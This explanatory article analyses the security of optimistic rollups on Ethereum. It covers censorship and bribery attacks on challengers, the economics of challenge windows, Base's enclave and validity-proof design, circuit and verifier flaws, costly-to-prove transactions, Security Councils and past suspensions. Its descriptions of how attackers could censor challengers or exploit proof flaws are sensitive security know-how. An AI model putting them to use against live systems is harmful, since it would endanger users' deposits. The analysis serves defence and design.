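A challenger cannot overcome strong censorship by paying more, because an attacker with a majority of the stake discards the blocks of any proposer who accepts the money. This attacker still cannot take ether from an ordinary account without the owner's signature, or make a rollup that requires validity proofs accept a false state. An optimistic rollup is more vulnerable, because the attacker can steal its deposits by blocking its challengers.

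The worry dates from when miners produced Ethereum's blocks. In *nearly zero cost attack scenario on optimistic rollup*, an attacker gains a majority of the mining power for less than $100,000 an hour, censors every challenge and steals $100 million. Mining rewards cover most of the cost. An attacker today would need stake instead, which the rest of the community can destroy by agreeing on a *fork*, a changed version of the chain that excludes the censors.

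The seven-day window is meant to leave time to counter censorship with a fork. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* allows one day to detect the censorship, five days to agree on, write and activate the fork, and one day for honest challengers to play the dispute.

That timetable is a judgement about how fast people can organize. Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days, but the fork after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, took nearly a month, according to a reply to L2BEAT. One fork may not be enough, either. An attacker with 76% of the stake could censor with 51 percentage points, lose those in the fork, and still hold a majority, with 25 of the remaining 49. L2BEAT suggests letting contracts look up the date of the latest fork and extend their clocks, but this would require changing Ethereum.

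Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, tried to let a contract detect strong censorship by itself. Censors who discard honest blocks leave empty slots. If 10% of proposers are honest and the censors discard all their blocks, about 69 of 688 slots should be empty, and the chance of seeing 34 or fewer is about one in a million. A count that low would therefore rule out sustained censorship after little more than two hours. But Ethereum announces proposers slightly in advance, so an attacker could wait for a run of slots that it controls. Felten abandoned the idea in 2024 after finding further attacks.

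### Chess clocks and the number of moves

Disputes with many rounds, as on OP Mainnet, give each side its own *chess clock*, so an attacker cannot use up the honest side's time by refusing to move. But time lost to censorship still comes off the honest side's clock.

A full dispute on OP Mainnet or in BoLD takes about 70 moves, of which the honest side makes 35. According to another reply to L2BEAT, players on OP Mainnet can typically prepare a move in under five minutes, except for one that takes up to three hours. Without censorship, the honest side therefore needs about six hours. Replacing the dispute with a single validity proof might save most of that time, but it would not shorten the six days reserved for detecting censorship and forking.

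More moves let an attacker spread the censorship out. It can hold back each of the 35 honest moves for just under five hours, then let about as much time pass on its own clock before replying. The delays to the honest moves add up to seven days, so the honest party's clock runs out. The timetable works only if people can also detect this pattern within a day.

### Bidding for a place in the block

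Economic censorship requires much less power over Ethereum. Most proposers already sell the contents of their blocks through an auction called MEV-Boost, so an attacker can outbid the challenger.

In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten, Mamageishvili and Sudakov model this as a game with one round per block. There are *T* rounds. The defender has a budget *D* and must get *N* transactions into *N* different blocks, while the attacker has a budget *A*. Each round goes as follows:

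1. The defender offers the proposer a tip for including its next transaction.
2. The attacker sees the tip and decides how much to offer for leaving the transaction out.
3. If the attacker's offer is at least as high as the tip, the transaction stays out and the attacker pays. Otherwise it goes in and the defender pays.

The side that loses a round keeps its money. The attacker wins the game by blocking *T* − *N* + 1 rounds, because the defender then has too few blocks left. The model assumes that proposers care only about the current round, which is reasonable because the next block usually has a different proposer.

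The attacker can force a win exactly when

*A* ≥ *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*.

Suppose the defender has $10 and needs two of five blocks. If it offers a $5 tip in every block, the attacker must spend $5 on each of four blocks to stop it, so $19 is not enough. With $20, the attacker can match tips of $5 or less and let higher ones through. The defender cannot afford two tips above $5, so it loses.

For BoLD, Berger and colleagues use 50,000 blocks, or about a week, and 60 honest transactions. They give the attacker $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held at the time, on the assumption that a successful attacker could steal all of it. The defender needs

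$10 billion × 60/49,941 ≈ $12 million,

or $200,000 per transaction. Each dollar in the defender's budget offsets $832 in the attacker's, because the attacker has to win nearly every block and the defender only 60.

BoLD's bonds give defenders an advantage of only about six to one. L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion of shorter windows, argues that defenders need a much larger advantage against censorship, because a winning defender recovers its bonds but not its tips.

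### Proposers who don't take bribes

About 2% of proposers use Ethereum's default software, which fills a block with the transactions that pay the most per unit of gas. To keep a challenge out of such a block, the attacker must fill it with transactions that pay a higher rate. A BoLD move used about 0.5 million of the 30 million gas then available per block, so the attacker had to buy the other 29.5 million and spend about 60 times as much as the defender.

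There are about 1,000 such blocks in a week. The attacker's best reply to a constant tip is to let the defender have 59 of them and block everything else:

49,000 ordinary blocks + 60 × 941 default blocks = 105,460 tips.

This is about twice the 49,941 tips the attacker would have to match if every proposer took bribes. If both sides play their best strategies, the defender needs $5.6 million instead of $12 million. At today's limit of 60 million gas, default blocks cost about twice as much to fill, so by the same calculation a defender with about $3.7 million would now be safe.

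Berger and colleagues also consider blocks with several proposers, any one of whom can include the challenge. The defender offers a single tip, shared among the proposers who include the challenge, while the attacker must bribe every proposer separately. With *m* proposers, the attacker is certain to win if its budget is *m* times the original threshold. If its budget is slightly lower than that, below *Dm*(*T* − 4*N* + 1)/*N*, the defender wins with probability extremely close to one. Twenty proposers would reduce the defender's $12 million to about $600,000.

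### One transaction or sixty

The formula also shows how much a shorter window would cost a defender. The table gives the budget needed against an attacker with $10 billion when all proposers take bribes:

| Window | Blocks | One transaction | Sixty transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $33 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 day | 7,200 | $1.39 million | $84 million |
| 5 days | 36,000 | $278,000 | $16.7 million |
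| 7 days | 50,400 | $198,000 | $11.9 million |

A dispute with many moves therefore needs a longer window or a richer defender, though the number of moves is not why the window is usually a week. L2BEAT considers a workaround in which claims normally become final after a short window, but the first challenge extends the window to seven days. The defender then needs to get only one transaction included before the short deadline.

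But the first transaction doesn't end the dispute, and the attacker can save its money for the rest. If the short window is one day and the defender then has a full week for its other 59 moves, it needs $1.39 million for the first move and $11.7 million for the others. The total of $13.1 million is only about 10% more than with a seven-day window from the start, and undisputed claims become final six days sooner.

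These budgets are rough guides. An attacker can post more bonds to open several disputes at once, which increases the number of moves the defender has to make. It could also knock the defender's computer offline, or push the defender's transaction out of the queue before any proposer sees it, and save its bribes for transactions that get through. But the model leaves out Ethereum's *base fee*, which rises exponentially when block after block is full, so an attacker could not fill blocks cheaply for long.

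### What users pay for the week

Most users avoid waiting out the window by going through a *liquidity provider*, which charges a fee to pay them at once on Ethereum, take over their claim on the rollup and wait in their place.

A provider that advances $10 million a day needs about $70 million in capital if each withdrawal takes seven days, but only $10 million if it takes one. At 5% annual interest, waiting to withdraw $10,000 costs about $9.60 with a seven-day window and $1.37 with a one-day window.

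The actual fee can be much higher when many people want to leave at once. A provider that has committed all its money cannot serve anyone else for a week, and it cannot predict what business it will miss. One bridge operator has described fees of 2% or more at such times, or $200 on the same withdrawal, and guessed that a one-day window would cap them at about 0.25%. Another expected that a one-day window would reduce providers' fees by only 20–30%, because locking up money for a day would still be fairly expensive and margins are already low. Some operators avoid the wait by moving their money back through a centralized exchange, which can take as little as 20 minutes but requires them to trust the exchange.

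### The case for five days

L2BEAT grades rollups by how much their users still have to trust the people who run them. Stage 2 is the strictest grade, while Stage 1 still accepts a Security Council that can make instant upgrades. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum window for Stage 1 from seven days to five and kept it at seven for Stage 2. L2BEAT reasoned that a rollup whose users already depend on a council need not also withstand an attack by someone with most of Ethereum's stake, which it considers less likely than a failure of the council.

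Without strong censorship, L2BEAT allows five days. One day is for economic censorship. If an attacker spent $100 billion on bribes, a defender could get one transaction included within a day by offering a tip of about $14 million. The other four days are for software bugs and attacks on the network. Buterin had suggested 12 hours as an upper bound for such failures, based on Ethereum's worst incidents in 2016, and L2BEAT multiplied this by eight.

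The change also settled the status of Arbitrum One, whose window had been 6 days and 8 hours by mistake. Its contracts count blocks, and the developers had assumed 13 seconds per block instead of 12.

A one-day allowance for a single transaction is of little use for judging a dispute that needs 35 honest moves. L2BEAT had earlier estimated that if 99% of proposers censored a transaction, it would need about three hours, or 917 blocks, for a 99.99% chance of getting in, since 0.99^917 is about 0.0001. Allowing that long for each of the 35 moves gives a total of about 4.5 days, which assumes very bad luck on every move. A chess clock lets a player use time saved on one move for another. If each block is an independent draw, there is a 99.99% chance that all 35 moves get in within about 21 hours.

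Some people want to go further and cut the window to a day or two, at least for Stage 1. They argue that an attacker with most of the stake would risk losing more in a fork than it could steal. Opponents reply that nobody could organize a fork in a day, so a shorter window would add billions of dollars to the reward for attacking Ethereum itself. A day is also little time for a new challenger to check its software and raise a bond of 3,600 ETH, or for a Security Council to agree on a response to a bug. Letting any single council member extend the window would help with both problems, but it would also let that member delay everyone.

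### Forcing transactions into blocks

*EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, describes fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (*FOCIL*), a design that reduces a proposer's control over which transactions go into an Ethereum block. Each member of a randomly chosen committee of validators publishes a list of pending transactions that belong in the next block. The block's builder must include them, and the voting validators reject a block that leaves them out. The first test network used committees of 16, according to its *focil-devnet-0 spec*.

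A single honest committee member could then get a challenge into a block. In the model with several proposers, 16 members would reduce the defender's budget against a $10 billion attacker to about $750,000. L2BEAT thought FOCIL might make a window of a couple of days safe against economic censorship.

A builder may still ignore the lists when the block is already full, though the rising base fee makes it expensive to keep blocks full for long. An attacker can also pay the proposer to publish no block. The attacker then has to bribe only one party again, as L2BEAT points out, but must also cover what the proposer loses by skipping its turn. FOCIL also doesn't prevent strong censorship, because a majority that controls the vote can ignore the lists.

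The developers have repeatedly postponed FOCIL. They first moved it out of Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, to keep that upgrade manageable (Ethereum Foundation, *checkpoint 8*, 2026). By April 2026 they had made it a main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá (Ethereum Foundation, *checkpoint 9*, 2026).

On 3 December 2026, Ethereum's core developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá too. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that FOCIL's champions, Thiery and Song, led the withdrawal and that all six teams developing Ethereum's execution software supported it. Developers cited FOCIL's complexity and wanted to focus on signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The decision still needs formal approval at a meeting the following week. If it stands, FOCIL will have no scheduled date, and challengers will still depend on one proposer at a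 time.

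## Base: from challenge games to hardware and validity proofs

OP Mainnet, Arbitrum and Cartesi let a proposer post a claim with no proof. Base, a rollup developed by the exchange Coinbase, had worked this way since October 2024, using Optimism's dispute game. In May 2026 Base, then the second-largest rollup, began requiring a proof with every claim.

Base gave two reasons for the change. Withdrawals took at least seven days because the full challenge window had to pass even if nobody disputed the claim. Somebody also had to challenge every false claim and pay for the dispute, which left Base open to a resource exhaustion attack. Base admitted that "centralized guardrails" were limiting this risk and did not want to depend on them permanently.

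Base (2026) first announced that the new system, part of an upgrade named Azul, would launch on 13 May. Base's *Overview* gives the main network activation time as 18:00 UTC on 28 May 2026. But The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that the new proofs were running by 21 May, and L2BEAT's *Base Chain* dates them to 26 May.

### A signature from an enclave, or a validity proof

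A claim on Base covers 600 blocks, or 20 minutes of activity. It lists 20 state commitments, one after every 30 blocks, and the proposer backs it with a bond of 0.05 ETH and at least one proof.

For ordinary claims, the proof comes from a *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE). This is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Base rents enclaves from Amazon. The enclave re-executes the 600 blocks and signs the results with a key that never leaves it. This takes far less computation than producing a validity proof.

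Because a signature alone does not show which program produced it, Amazon's hardware issues an *attestation*, a signed document that ties the enclave's key to a hash of the program inside. Base's *Proof Contracts* specifies that an operator must present an attestation less than an hour old to add a key to the contract's list. The contract accepts a signature only if the key is on the list, the program's hash is the expected one, and the proposer is on a list of approved proposers.

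The alternative is a validity proof made with Succinct's SP1, which proves the execution of ordinary programs. Anyone may use such a proof to post a claim, add a second proof to an existing claim, or dispute a claim that has only an enclave's signature.

A claim with one proof becomes final after five days, and a claim with both after one day. The single-proof wait was originally seven days, but Base shortened it in its next upgrade, Beryl, in the summer of 2026. Base (2026) acknowledged that the one-day route is "rarely used" because validity proofs cost too much, so most withdrawals have become only two days faster.

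### When two proofs disagree

Suppose an attacker steals an enclave's key, takes over an approved proposer's account and posts a claim that goes wrong between blocks 361 and 390. An honest node compares the claim's 20 commitments with its own and finds the first mismatch at the thirteenth. The node's operator makes a validity proof showing that running the next 30 blocks from the twelfth commitment leads to a different state from the one claimed. If the contract accepts this proof and nobody overturns it, the claim fails and the challenger receives the proposer's bond.

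This is a bisection game without the search, because the proposer has already posted the intermediate commitments. The contract checks a proof of one minute of blocks instead of executing one machine instruction. If the proof system is sound, nobody can refute a correct claim or delay it with a false challenge.

The challenger needs no bond but must pay for the proof. Shoup estimated that proving an hour of Arbitrum One would cost at most 0.8 ETH, or about 0.013 ETH per minute. If Base costs about the same to prove, the 0.05 ETH reward covers the expense, but only for the challenger whose proof arrives first. Lee, Nguyen and Lee warned about this race.

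The contract waits before closing the dispute (another seven days in Base's original specification), because the validity proof itself might be faulty. If someone responds in that time with a validity proof of the proposer's thirteenth commitment, the two validity proofs contradict each other. The contract has no way to determine which is false, but the contradiction shows that the proof system has accepted something false. The contract then cancels the challenge and stops accepting validity proofs in every game until Base upgrades or reconfigures the system. It likewise stops accepting enclave proofs if two enclave signatures contradict each other.

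Defeating an enclave's claim with a validity proof does not trigger this shutdown. Base runs its own challenger, which can turn the enclaves off by producing a contradicting enclave signature.

The rule stops a broken proof system only after someone notices the false result and proves the correct one. It also leaves users worse off, because if validity proofs are off, only approved proposers can post claims, and everyone depends on Base until it repairs the contracts.

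### Why L2BEAT still calls Base optimistic

L2BEAT counts a rollup as optimistic if it can accept an unchallenged state without a validity proof, even if the system also uses such proofs. On Base, a claim with only an enclave's signature becomes final if nobody challenges it for five days. If the enclave signed a false result, the users' money again depends on an honest challenger disputing it in time.

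That challenger has to get only one transaction onto Ethereum, compared with 35 on OP Mainnet, so censoring it with bribes is much harder. An outsider also cannot exhaust the challenger's funds by posting thousands of false claims, because each claim would need a proof that the contract accepts. Base argues that the remaining delay mainly gives people time to find and disable a faulty prover.

However, leaving Base without the operator's help has become harder. If the operator stopped posting claims, a user could post them instead, but only with validity proofs. Each claim must begin where an earlier one ended and cover exactly 600 blocks, so catching up on one day would take 72 claims and 3.6 ETH in bonds, plus the cost of proving the whole day.

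Users also have to trust the people who control the contracts. According to L2BEAT, an upgrade needs three of six signatures from Coinbase and eight of eleven from Base's Security Council. Once both have signed, the upgrade can take effect immediately, so users have no time to withdraw first. The council approved one change on June 22, 2026, Coinbase approved it the next day, and it took effect 43 minutes later.

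Coinbase can add or remove enclaves without the council, and so can the holder of a single separate key. Coinbase cannot register any key it likes, because registration requires Amazon's attestation and the hash of the approved program is in a contract that only Coinbase and the council together can replace. But Coinbase could remove every enclave, which would stop ordinary claims.

### Fraud proofs and validity proofs compared

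Base presents its design as a step towards a validity proof for every claim and near-instant withdrawals. Such a rollup would have no use for a challenger, but it would depend on other things:

| | Interactive fraud proofs | A validity proof for every claim |
|---|---|---|
| What has to hold | One honest challenger has the data, the money and access to layer 1, and the contract executes a single step correctly | The proof system is sound, its circuits follow the rollup's rules, and someone can produce the proofs |
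| Cost when nobody cheats | Running nodes and locking up bonds | Proving everything, which Shoup put at up to $14 million a year for Arbitrum One |
| Cost under attack | Bonds and gas for every dispute, up to 361 ETH for the challengers in a full game on OP Mainnet | No disputes to fund, but attackers can make blocks expensive to prove |
| Time to finality | About a week, or longer in a dispute | As soon as the contract has checked the proof |
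| Typical failures | Nobody challenges in time, or the emulator and the contract disagree | The contract accepts a false proof, or nobody can prove a correct result |

The two approaches also differ in the data a rollup must publish. A rollup with validity proofs can publish only the changes to its state, while one with fraud proofs has to publish every transaction so that challengers can recompute the result, according to *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025).

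In a fraud-proof system, a false claim stays public for days before anyone can withdraw money based on it. With a validity proof and no delay, an attacker who finds a flaw can withdraw as soon as the contract accepts the forged proof. The benefit of the faster design therefore depends on how often such flaws turn up.

### Circuits that allow too much or too little

To prove a computation, developers translate it into a *circuit*, a set of equations that every correct run must satisfy. Suppose a program divides 7 by 2. The circuit can require a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* such that 7 = 2*q* + *r*. The correct answer, 3 with remainder 1, satisfies this equation, but so does 1 with remainder 5, so the circuit must also require *r* to be less than 2. If the developers forget this condition, a cheat can prove a false quotient. If they mistakenly require *r* to be less than 1, nobody can prove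 the division of an odd number.

Both kinds of mistake occur in live systems. *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five security patches made between January and August 2026 to ZKsync, a group of rollups that use validity proofs. One fixed a condition that could have made valid batches of transactions unprovable. Another fixed a cryptographic weakness in the proof system.

In May 2026, ten failing transactions left Abstract, a chain that runs on ZKsync's software, with a batch that nobody could prove. According to the *Incident Report*, the options were to undo the batch or approve it without a proof. The Security Council reviewed the batch by hand, found it had not corrupted any stored data, and approved it. Users relied on the council's judgement for that batch, as they do when a council overrides a fraud-proof game.

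The Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025) describes a flaw in OpenVM, the proving software used by Scroll, another rollup with validity proofs. The flaw could have let a sequencer (the party that orders a rollup's transactions) and a prover collude to pass invalid proofs. A different flaw, in February 2026, could have stopped Scroll from finalizing its blocks. One cryptographic operation lacked a check, so the sequencer and the prover could compute different results, according to the council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026).

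The flaw that Scroll repaired in November 2026 was in the contract that checks proofs on Ethereum. A validity proof should count only for its own *public inputs*, the values that specify what it proves, such as the rollup's new state. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) summarizes Scroll's upgrade report, which explains that someone could have reused a valid proof with different public inputs. With one valid proof, an attacker could have finalized an invented state and an invented list of withdrawals.

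The attacker would also have needed permission to submit proofs. Scroll gives this permission only to approved provers, but if seven days pass without any finalization, a mode begins in which anyone can submit proofs. Scroll reported that this mode never began. It learned of the flaw from a bug bounty report on 3 November, registered a repaired verifier on 10 November, and found that all 748 finalizations in the vulnerable period had used regular proofs.

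So the approved list, not the proof system, kept outsiders from exploiting the flaw. A fully open rollup would not have had that protection. On Base, two independent proofs and a delay are meant to provide it instead, at least for withdrawals that use both proofs.

More such flaws will probably be found as searching for them gets easier. In *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), an AI auditor finds a critical flaw in an OpenVM library that would let a cheater forge the result of a cryptographic check. The developers fixed the library, but attackers can run the same kind of search. Base also learned of a flaw from outside, when a participant in its pre-launch audit competition reported that the program behind its validity proofs could present an early state as the state after a later block (Immunefi, *OP-Succinct EndOfSource relabels an early output root as a later AggregateVerifier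 sequence*, 2026).

### Making blocks expensive to prove

An attacker can also slow down a validity rollup without finding an error in its circuits. Gas charges reflect the work of executing an operation, not of proving it, and some operations take little computation to execute but a great deal to prove.

Chaliasos and colleagues measured the proving work per unit of gas for different operations and built transactions, which they call *prover killers*, from the operations that needed the most. These transactions delayed finality by more than eight hours, about 94 times the usual wait, and cost the rollup $42.26 per block in proving expenses that the fees did not cover. Withdrawals stop while the provers catch up, but the attacker cannot steal anything this way.

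The researchers reported their attacks to the rollup teams, each of which adopted at least one countermeasure. For the long term, the researchers recommend charging separately for proving, so that whoever submits a transaction pays for its proof. Optimistic rollups normally avoid the problem because they don't generate validity proofs, but they face it if they use such proofs to settle disputes.

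### A proof only when someone objects

A rollup can also stay optimistic and settle disputes with a validity proof instead of a long challenge game, as in Shoup's hybrid. Succinct sells this to rollups as OP Succinct Lite, and Boundless' *Introducing OP Kailua* describes another version. Optimism's own specification, *ZK Dispute Game*, works as follows.

1. A proposer posts a state commitment and a bond.
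2. Anyone may challenge it before a deadline by posting another bond. The challenger does not have to prove anything.
3. A challenge starts a new deadline, by which someone must submit a validity proof of the claim. Anyone may do so.
4. If a valid proof arrives in time, the proposer wins. If not, the challenger wins.

The contract accepts only one challenge per claim, since a second one could restart the deadline and delay the result. A claim fails automatically if the earlier claim it builds on has failed.

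When nobody objects, this costs no more than an ordinary optimistic rollup. In a dispute, one proof replaces dozens of moves, and the challenger risks one bond of known size instead of a series of increasing bonds. But honest proposers must now be able to prove any correct claim that someone disputes. Coutinho and Teixeira's objection about funding many proofs at once applies here too. Optimism lets each chain set the bond sizes and both deadlines, and warns that low bonds invite spam while high ones keep honest people out.

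Prover killers are also more dangerous in this design. A block that is very hard to prove delays a rollup that proves everything, but here the deadline may pass before the proof is ready. A correct claim then loses, along with every claim built on it. Optimism acknowledges that this could happen, for example, if an attacker floods a group of chains with messages to each other. Provers can divide the work into smaller proofs, but only to a limited extent, and the Guardian can cancel the games.

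Unlike Optimism, Base puts the burden of proof on the challenger. If an attacker had a stolen enclave key and could fill 30 blocks with transactions that nobody could prove in five days, a false claim would stand unless the people who control the contracts cancelled it. Under Optimism's rule, a claim that nobody can prove loses once someone disputes it. That is safer for deposits but makes correct claims easier to block.

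On 3 December 2026 Optimism released software for running this game. Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) summarizes the release notes. One package is a proposer that posts claims and, if someone challenges them, requests a proof from Succinct's proving network. It defends only its own claims and those of addresses the operator has chosen. A separate tool challenges false claims. The other package contains the programs used to produce the proofs. One proves a stretch of a chain's history, and another combines these proofs into a result the contract can check. An operator can also have every claim proved without waiting for a challenge, which settles claims sooner but costs money each time.

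After the release, OP Mainnet still settles disputes with the interactive game, and withdrawals still take about a week. To switch to the new game, Optimism would have to add it to OP Mainnet's contracts, and the Guardian would have to select it as the game that withdrawals rely on. Even then, an unproved claim would have to wait out a challenge window.

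## The record of live fraud-proof systems since 2021

The two best-known optimistic rollups ran for years before outsiders could dispute anything on them. Arbitrum One opened in August 2021 and Optimism, now OP Mainnet, in December 2021, according to Blockworks' *So your layer-2 is 'secured by Ethereum'*. Both projects said that fraud proofs gave them Ethereum's security, but only approved validators could use the proofs on Arbitrum One, and Optimism did not have any yet.

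| From | Network | Who could dispute a claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Arbitrum One | Approved validators |
| December 2021 | OP Mainnet | Nobody |
| 10 June 2024 | OP Mainnet | Anyone |
| 16 August 2024 | OP Mainnet | The Optimism Foundation |
| September 2024 | OP Mainnet | Anyone |
| October 2024 | Base | Anyone |
| 12 February 2025 | Arbitrum One | Anyone |

For two and a half years, Optimism's users relied on its operator to post correct states. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) called the claim that Optimism borrowed Ethereum's security a "false underlying premise". Karl Floersch, who ran OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, told CoinDesk that the team had deleted its whole system and rewritten it.

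Arbitrum had working fraud proofs from the start, but because of delay attacks it let only validators on an approved list take part until it launched BoLD on Arbitrum One and its sister chain Nova, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025).

### The suspension of August 2024

OP Mainnet opened its dispute game before outside auditors had examined it. They had reviewed the safeguards around the game, and Optimism had scheduled an audit of the game for the following month, according to its *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024). OP Labs considered this order safe because the safeguards could contain any bug in the game.

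Three auditors, Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena, found the flaws. Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, lists twelve that needed fixing: two of high severity, three medium and seven low. These are the five most serious:

| Flaw | What could have happened | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did not check the limits of memory requests | An address could wrap around to zero, giving an attacker access to the running program's own code | High |
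| The contract passed the wrong block number to the machine | An attacker could defeat a correct claim about block 13 with a run that continued to block 14 | High |
| A large preimage could skip its challenge period | An attacker could load false data without giving anyone time to object | Medium |
| A call with too little gas could overwrite a correct result | The machine would read an error message in place of the result, and the wrong side could win | Medium |
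| Clock extensions were shorter than the wait for a large preimage | Honest challengers could lose bonds, although the game would still reach the right result | Medium |

The memory flaw was the most dangerous in principle, because an attacker who controlled the program could make it approve a false state. Nobody demonstrated an attack, and OP Labs believed that protections in the Go programming language made one infeasible. One reply to *Upgrade Proposal #10* objected that Cantina had rated the flaw critical and that calling it "High" was misleading.

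The block-number flaw was cheaper to exploit because an attacker did not have to play to the bottom of the game, where the bonds are largest. Cannon could also fail without an attacker, because it had about 1.1 GB of memory and could not free any during a run. It ran out of memory on Optimism's test network and came close on the main one. A crash like this during a dispute would have blocked a correct claim.

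On 16 August, 67 days after the launch, the Optimism Foundation switched withdrawals to a fallback game with a single trusted proposer run by OP Labs. It did this as *Deputy Guardian*, a role the Security Council could revoke. The June contracts already contained the switch, so using it required no change to the contracts' code.

Nobody had exploited the flaws, according to Mofi, and users lost no deposits. But the switch invalidated all pending withdrawals, so someone who had started one six days before the repair would wait 13 days in total.

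The fallback removed the danger from the flaws but increased the risk from the Foundation. Only the Foundation's side could now propose or challenge claims, and only the Security Council could cancel a false one, which required ten of its 13 signatures. L2BEAT's *Stages update* points out that the Foundation could have posted a false state, bribed four council members to do nothing, waited seven days and taken everything in the bridge.

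The Granite upgrade, scheduled for 11 September, repaired the contracts, and disputes were again open to anyone that month, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). OP Labs reviewed the repairs itself and chose not to commission another audit. A delegate argued that a fix for existing bugs should not pass without an audit. Another participant worried that a system that often falls back on trusted parties loses much of the benefit of proofs.

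The Foundation no longer has the power it used that August. It can only pause withdrawals, and a pause expires after three months unless the Security Council extends it.

### What a Security Council may do at each stage

In June 2023 L2BEAT introduced the stages by which it grades rollups, developing an idea that Buterin had proposed the previous November. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* and its accompanying specification set these rules for optimistic rollups:

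| Stage | Who must be able to challenge | What the council may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least five outsiders | The rollup need not have a council, and its operators may change the contracts at any time |
| 1 | Anyone, or a limited list that includes the council's members | It may change the contracts instantly, but anyone else must give users seven days to leave |
| 2 | Anyone | It may act instantly only on errors that the contracts can detect, such as two contradictory proofs; any other change must leave users 30 days |

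From Stage 1 onward, a council must have at least eight members from varied companies and countries, and 75% of them must sign before it can act. Apart from bugs, compromising that 75% must be the only way to block withdrawals indefinitely or push through a false withdrawal.

Arbitrum's council can immediately change any of the rollup's contracts if nine of its 12 members sign, according to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*. Delays on ordinary upgrades give users ten days to withdraw. In October 2026 the council stopped people from activating new programs in Stylus, the part of Arbitrum that runs contracts compiled to WebAssembly, while existing programs kept running.

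OP Mainnet upgrades need approval from both the council and the Foundation, but they can take effect immediately. If the council falls below eight members, its control passes to the Foundation. L2BEAT's judgment here is not fully independent, because it joined OP Mainnet's council in February 2025.

In *Keynote*, a talk by L2BEAT's founder, Kiepuszewski (2024) explains why fraud proofs matter even when a council can change everything. Without a proof system, a dishonest proposer needs to bribe just enough members to block the council from acting, and those members only have to be unavailable, for example by losing their keys or taking a long flight. With a working proof system, a false claim fails even if the council does nothing, so the attacker has to bribe enough members to sign something malicious. For Arbitrum's council, that is nine members instead of four.

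The stages do not measure whether the proof system is free of bugs. L2BEAT warns that a team can easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) also says that moving to Stage 2 too quickly is a mistake, especially if it takes effort away from work on the proof system.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief finds a usable flaw in the proofs. A council of 13 needs ten signatures to stop the theft, and each member independently has a 10% chance of failing to respond. The thief then succeeds only if four or more members fail to respond. The chance of that is 3.4%, so the council reduces the risk of theft from 1% to 0.034%.

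A single event, such as a flaw in the wallets that members use, could also give an attacker ten signatures. If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000, the total risk with the council rises to about 0.13%, still well below 1%. But if developers reduced the risk from flawed proofs to 0.05%, the rollup would be safer without the council, because the council's own 0.1% risk would be larger. The result depends heavily on how likely the members are to fail together, and nobody has good data on that.

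### How many rollups outsiders can challenge

Proof systems were rare outside the largest networks until recently. In November 2024 Kiepuszewski said that most layer 2 networks had none, and that OP Mainnet and Base were the only chains built with Optimism's software that had one. Chains built with Arbitrum's software had one, but often with very few approved challengers. On some, the proposer was the only approved challenger, so it could dispute only its own claims.

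In June 2025 L2BEAT stopped listing optimistic chains as rollups unless at least five outsiders could challenge them. Of the 136 projects it reviewed under its new rules, 26 kept their status as layer 2 networks, and eight had reached Stage 1 by that August, according to Bankless. Six of those eight were optimistic: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Ink and Kinto.

Kinto met the same standard as the others in a different way, by using its Security Council as an approved challenger. A false claim could therefore succeed only if all eight members refused to dispute it. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposes to exclude such arrangements by requiring a Stage 1 rollup to remain safe even if its council disappears. L2BEAT judged that Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink already met the proposed requirement.

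In early May 2026 L2BEAT listed 24 rollups, ten of them optimistic, with about $30.4 billion in assets between them. To be listed, each of the ten had to allow at least five outside challengers. The four that L2BEAT had judged safe without their councils let anyone challenge, and they held more than 99% of those assets. Arbitrum One and Base together held 93%. Base has since changed its proof system. Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet were still at Stage 1 in autumn 2026.

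These shares look better than the whole field does, because L2BEAT moves chains without a proper proof system to a separate list.

### Disputes on live chains

Public accounts of disputes over real claims are scarce. The 2024 Kroma challenge that Lee cites involved a misconfigured virtual machine, so it is evidence of a software error rather than attempted theft. Kroma narrowed a dispute to one block and then required the challenger to provide a validity proof.

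Kroma's Security Council could override the result of any dispute or delete any posted state, according to L2BEAT's *Kroma*. The contract accepted two kinds of proof, one of which did not check that the block came from the transactions published on Ethereum. L2BEAT considered the proof system not fully functional and did not grade Kroma even at Stage 0. The rollup shut down on 30 June 2025, ten days after the announcement that users should withdraw.

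One software error and no confirmed fraud are too little evidence to estimate how often either happens. A proper count would require going through the dispute contracts' public transactions on Ethereum and separating attempted thefts from tests and mistakes. Some cases would still be doubtful, because a false claim posted by accident can look the same as one posted by a thief.

There is more evidence about flaws that could have affected a dispute, because auditors keep finding them. In January 2026 an audit found three places where Kona, which was then Optimism's backup program, could derive a different chain from the one ordinary nodes followed. Optimism gave the fixes to chain operators privately and published them in March, after the last operator had upgraded.

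Celo, a network whose dispute game uses some of the same code, fixed two flaws on 28 April 2026. One could have let whoever publishes the chain's data make legitimate proofs fail. The other was that the program set a proof's starting point to zero instead of the state the parties had agreed on, which a malicious proposer could have exploited.

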